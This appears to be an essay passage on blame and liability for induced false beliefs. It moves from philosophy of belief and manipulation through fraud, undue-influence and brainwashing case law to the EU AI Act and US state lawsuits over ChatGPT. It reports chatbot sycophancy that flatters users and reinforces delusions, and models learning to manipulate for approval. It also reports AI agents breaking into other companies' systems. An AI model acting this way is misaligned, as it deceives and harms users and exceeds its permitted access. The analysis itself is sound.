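The best-known case for blaming believers is W. K. Clifford's essay "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). In it, a shipowner plans to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe but talks himself out of his doubts, and the ship sinks. Clifford held that the owner's sincerity didn't excuse him, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had, and that he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

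The owner could not have believed in his ship just by deciding to, but philosophers have explained in two ways how he can still be to blame. Some trace the blame to an earlier act he did control, such as not having the ship inspected. In Holly Smith's example from 1983, a doctor harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he hasn't read the medical journal that warned against it. He is to blame for not reading the journal, even though he was doing his best for the baby by then. Pamela Hieronymi thinks no earlier act is needed. On her view, people who believe a claim have settled a question for themselves, so it is fair to ask for their reasons and to criticize them if those reasons are bad.

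Their approaches can lead to different verdicts on Marta. Suppose she heard her colleagues coughing and it never occurred to her that the solvent might be the cause. Hieronymi could still criticize her for giving the coughing too little weight. Gideon Rosen, who holds a strict version of the tracing view, would blame her only if she had at some point knowingly neglected to find out. By his standard, almost all deceived people are blameless, including many who were careless.

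The case for blaming the persuader starts from Richard Moran's view that a speaker who tells someone a claim is true offers an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. When Marta's sister asks how Marta knows the solvent is harmless, Marta can refer her to the manager, who assured Marta that it was. This argument is much harder to apply to chatbots. Brooks received many assurances from ChatGPT that his theory was sound, but it is unclear who, if anyone, took responsibility for their truth.

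Overcoming Bias' *Blame Victims For Lies* argues that people who choose to be gullible share a lot of the responsibility for the lies they hear, because their gullibility tempts others to lie to them. Its main example is voters, whose leaders lie to them because it works. The argument is fairly strong for voters, since voters who reward liars also harm people who weren't fooled. It is much weaker for Peter Reilly, who was 18, hadn't slept, and didn't choose to be gullible in any meaningful sense.

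Even where the argument applies, blaming the victim doesn't reduce the liar's guilt, just as an unlocked door doesn't make a burglar less guilty. An observer can think that Marta should have asked about the coughing without thinking any better of her manager.

### Whether paltering is manipulation

Suppose Marta's manager says, truthfully, that the solvent has never put anyone in hospital, and she concludes that it is safe. He might know that the damage takes years to show. Or he might never have looked into it, and have mentioned the hospital record only because it stops complaints. The main definitions of manipulation classify these two managers differently:

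| Manipulation is | He knows the danger | He never checked |
|---|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses reasoning | No | No |
| Pressure that falls short of coercion | No | No |
| Tricking someone into a state of mind that the persuader thinks is faulty | Yes | Probably not |
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Yes | Probably |
| Influence by someone who doesn't care whether he is giving good reasons | Yes | Yes |

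On the bypassing definition, neither manager manipulates Marta, because she reasons from a true fact to a conclusion it seems to support. The first manager doesn't pressure her either. A defender of these definitions could say that he deceives her and that calling it manipulation adds nothing.

Under Robert Noggle's trickery definition, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong by the manipulator's own standards. This explains why lying and guilt-tripping seem to belong in the same category, but the definition is hard to apply to a chatbot because it depends on what the persuader thinks. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which avoids some of that difficulty. Their definition may not fit the case of a worker who knows that her manager selects his facts and is misled anyway.

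Michael Klenk's definition, which is based on carelessness, fits chatbots best. A sycophantic chatbot says what pleases its users, whether or not it gives them good reasons, and nobody has to intend any particular falsehood. But the definition also covers much of ordinary life, including advertising jingles and friends who say whatever will cheer someone up. A government could hardly punish all of this, so legislators and courts have added conditions.

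### What a victim of fraud must prove

Details vary, but an American who sues for fraud generally has to prove five things:

1. The defendant made a false statement about an important fact. "The solvent is harmless" would count, while "this is a great place to work" would not.
2. He knew that it was false, or didn't care whether it was true. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tram company's directors had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They were wrong, but the House of Lords held that an honest belief isn't fraud, even if it is careless.
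3. He meant the victim to act on it.
4. The victim justifiably relied on it.
5. She suffered a loss as a result.

The fourth requirement means that a victim must normally have believed the lie. Marta could not claim that her manager had defrauded her in her first month, because she did not believe him then. A year later, she could at least argue that she had stopped wearing her respirator because of what he said.

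Courts have changed their minds about whether a victim's gullibility excuses the deceiver. In 1703, the English Chief Justice John Holt saw no reason to prosecute one man for making a fool of another. In 1937, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that told customers its encyclopedia was free and that they were paying only for updates. Justice Hugo Black wrote that "Laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious."

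A victim's gullibility can defeat some private lawsuits. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of someone who buys a horse that the seller called sound. He can't recover his money if he looked at the horse first and it plainly had only one eye, but he didn't have to hire a vet. In *Field v. Mans* (1995), the Supreme Court explained that justifiable reliance depends on the particular victim's knowledge and circumstances, and that a victim need not have been as careful as a reasonable person. In federal prosecutions for mail or wire fraud, the government doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie.

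These rules divide responsibility much as Tyler Burge would, since they protect trust until there is an obvious reason for doubt.

### Half-truths

Paltering can be fraud. Under the Restatement, a true statement counts as fraudulent if the speaker knows that it misleads because of what he left out. The manager who knew about the slow damage and mentioned only the hospital record could therefore be liable, while one who said nothing about the solvent probably would not be, unless he had some other duty to speak.

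In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court made the same distinction for statements to investors. It compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

Perjury law is more lenient. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in 1973, because a lawyer who gets an evasive answer can ask again. A customer or an employee often doesn't know there is anything to ask, which may justify the stricter rule outside court.

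### Undue influence

A person can also cancel an agreement made under undue influence, even if nobody lied to her. Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, had been arrested on a charge of homosexual activity and had gone 40 hours without sleep when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment. They told him to resign immediately or face dismissal and publicity, and he resigned. After a court dismissed the charges, he asked for his job back.

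In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the appeal court found that Odorizzi had no case for duress or fraud but could argue undue influence. It listed the usual signs of undue influence: a discussion at an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, warnings about the consequences of delay, several persuaders against one person, and no chance to consult an adviser. Much of this list would also describe Reilly's interrogation.

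A person who believed an absurd lie may struggle to win a fraud case, but having been ill, exhausted or dependent on the persuader strengthens a claim of undue influence. The remedy for undue influence is milder, though. The court usually undoes the transaction, which is little help to someone who has lost three years or a marriage to a false belief.

### "Brainwashing" in court

American courts have been much less receptive to the claim that a persuader took over someone's mind. In February 1974, the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small revolutionary group, kidnapped Patty Hearst, the 19-year-old granddaughter of a newspaper owner. The group kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks. In April she announced that she had joined her captors and then helped them rob a San Francisco bank. At her trial in 1976, the defence called Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed prisoners released from China,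 and two other experts on coercion.

When Patty Hearst was tried for bank robbery, American law recognized duress as a defence but not brainwashing. Duress required that she had robbed the bank because she feared for her life. If her captors had really converted her, she had robbed it willingly, so the more completely they had changed her beliefs, the weaker her defence was. The prosecution pointed out that a month after the robbery, while alone in a van, she had fired a gun to help two of the group escape from a shop. The jury convicted her. President Carter released her after 22 months in prison, and President Clinton later pardoned her.

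In 1978 the law professor Richard Delgado proposed a new defence for people like Hearst, arguing that a captive's criminal intentions are not really her own. Joshua Dressler objected that outside influences shape everyone's intentions, and that a court can't easily distinguish the influence of captors from that of bad parents or violent neighbourhoods. But captors, unlike bad parents, deliberately cut a person off from everyone who might disagree with them, and a court could use that difference to tell the cases apart. That makes a good case for a lighter sentence, if not for acquittal.

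The defendant in *United States v. Fishman* (1990) had not been held captive. Charged with mail fraud, Steven Fishman pleaded insanity, claiming that the Church of Scientology had influenced his mind. He wanted to call the psychologist Margaret Singer and Richard Ofshe, the sociologist who had invented an incident to test Paul Ingram's memory. The judge excluded their testimony about thought reform. He found that scientists did not generally accept applying research on confined and physically abused prisoners to religious groups that used neither confinement nor physical abuse.

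The claimants did better in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988) because they could identify specific lies. Members of the Unification Church had approached David Molko and Tracy Leal in California and denied having any religious connection. Both learned of the connection while staying at the group's camps, and joined anyway. Deprogrammers later abducted them and persuaded them to leave the church, and Molko and Leal then sued it.

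The church replied that the recruits had known its identity when they joined, so they hadn't relied on the lie. Singer and another expert argued that by then the recruits could no longer choose freely. California's Supreme Court sent the fraud claim to trial and allowed Molko to seek the return of $6,000 he had given the church. The court rejected the recruits' claim that the church had imprisoned them by threatening divine punishment, because religious freedom protects such warnings.

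Hearst and Fishman argued unsuccessfully that brainwashing excused their own crimes, while Molko and Leal used the claim of brainwashing to explain why an earlier lie still mattered after they had discovered it. Courts seem more willing to hold a persuader responsible for an identifiable lie than to excuse someone because of a process whose effects they can't measure.

### What the European Union prohibits

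Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation by AI, and has applied since February 2025. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission lists what an authority must establish:

- Somebody put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
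- The techniques had the aim or the effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they made one they would not otherwise have made.
- This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

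The ban differs from fraud law mainly in not requiring intent. The European Commission says it can apply if a system picks up manipulative habits from its training data, or learns in training to win human approval by manipulation, which describes sycophancy fairly well. The ban may also cover paltering, since the Commission counts misleading as well as false information, and cites a European court's view that accurate information can mislead if someone presents it in a distorting way.

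A chatbot that convinces someone that the moon landings were fake violates Article 5(1)(a) only if the belief leads, or is reasonably likely to lead, to a harmful decision. Most of the belief change that Costello and colleagues measured would therefore fall outside the ban. Brooks's case is closer to falling within it, since he acted on his belief and his health suffered, and the guidelines cover psychological harm that builds up over time.

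The European Commission says that a chatbot that produces falsehoods by accident may not count as deceptive, especially if the company has warned users, added safeguards, and doesn't intend the chatbot for sensitive subjects such as health. Incidental manipulation may also fall outside the ban if the company took proper precautions. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they can consider the effect on a particular person if the manipulation was tailored to that person. This exception could matter a great deal for chatbots, because a long conversation with one is always somewhat tailored to the user.

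The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the conditions set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements. Regulators have focused more on other dangers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer.

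### The American lawsuits against OpenAI

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5(1)(a), so states have used their consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Texas followed nine days later. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) points out that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the Senate with the support of Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI. California sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and putting the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

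In the eight October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also say that the company falsely called ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable. The harms they list include dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of suicide, violence, paranoia and delusions. They cite the chatbot's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win trust, and that it then abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions.

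The states have chosen the argument that is easier to prove. Their main claim concerns what OpenAI told its customers, so they don't have to show that a chatbot intended anything. Consumer protection law also generally requires the government to prove less than it would in a fraud case. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission policy that many states follow, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The government doesn't have to prove that any particular customer believed the claim, though some states require proof of intent before a court can impose penalties.

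Individuals who sue over their own delusions or a relative's death face a harder task because they must usually show that the chatbot caused the harm. Lawyers filed four more such cases in San Francisco on the day the eight states filed theirs, and a dozen others were already under way.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and all the incidents in the suits may predate it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states answer that the current version may be no safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, also said that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

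These are still allegations, and much of the argument so far has been about procedure. In September, a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida wants that court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

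In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. This may matter when the courts consider what OpenAI knew. The company can use the withdrawal as evidence that it fixes such problems, and the states can use it as evidence that the company had known about the danger for more than a year.

### Companies' own rules

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would deal with it through its rules for how models should behave and its rules for users, such as a ban on using its models for political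 campaigning.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's framework has focused on other dangers, but the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 prohibits them from creating false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which amounts to a ban on paltering.

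European rules may make some of these differences less important. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, must assess four major risks, including harmful manipulation. The code covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, so in that respect it is wider than Article 5(1)(a).

A company's written rules are a poor guide to how its models behave. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework, but in the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, its model usually didn't argue for the conspiracy theory when told to. The models from Google and Anthropic usually argued for it. A regulator trying to learn which company had taken more care to protect people from false beliefs would have learned more from that experiment than from the frameworks.
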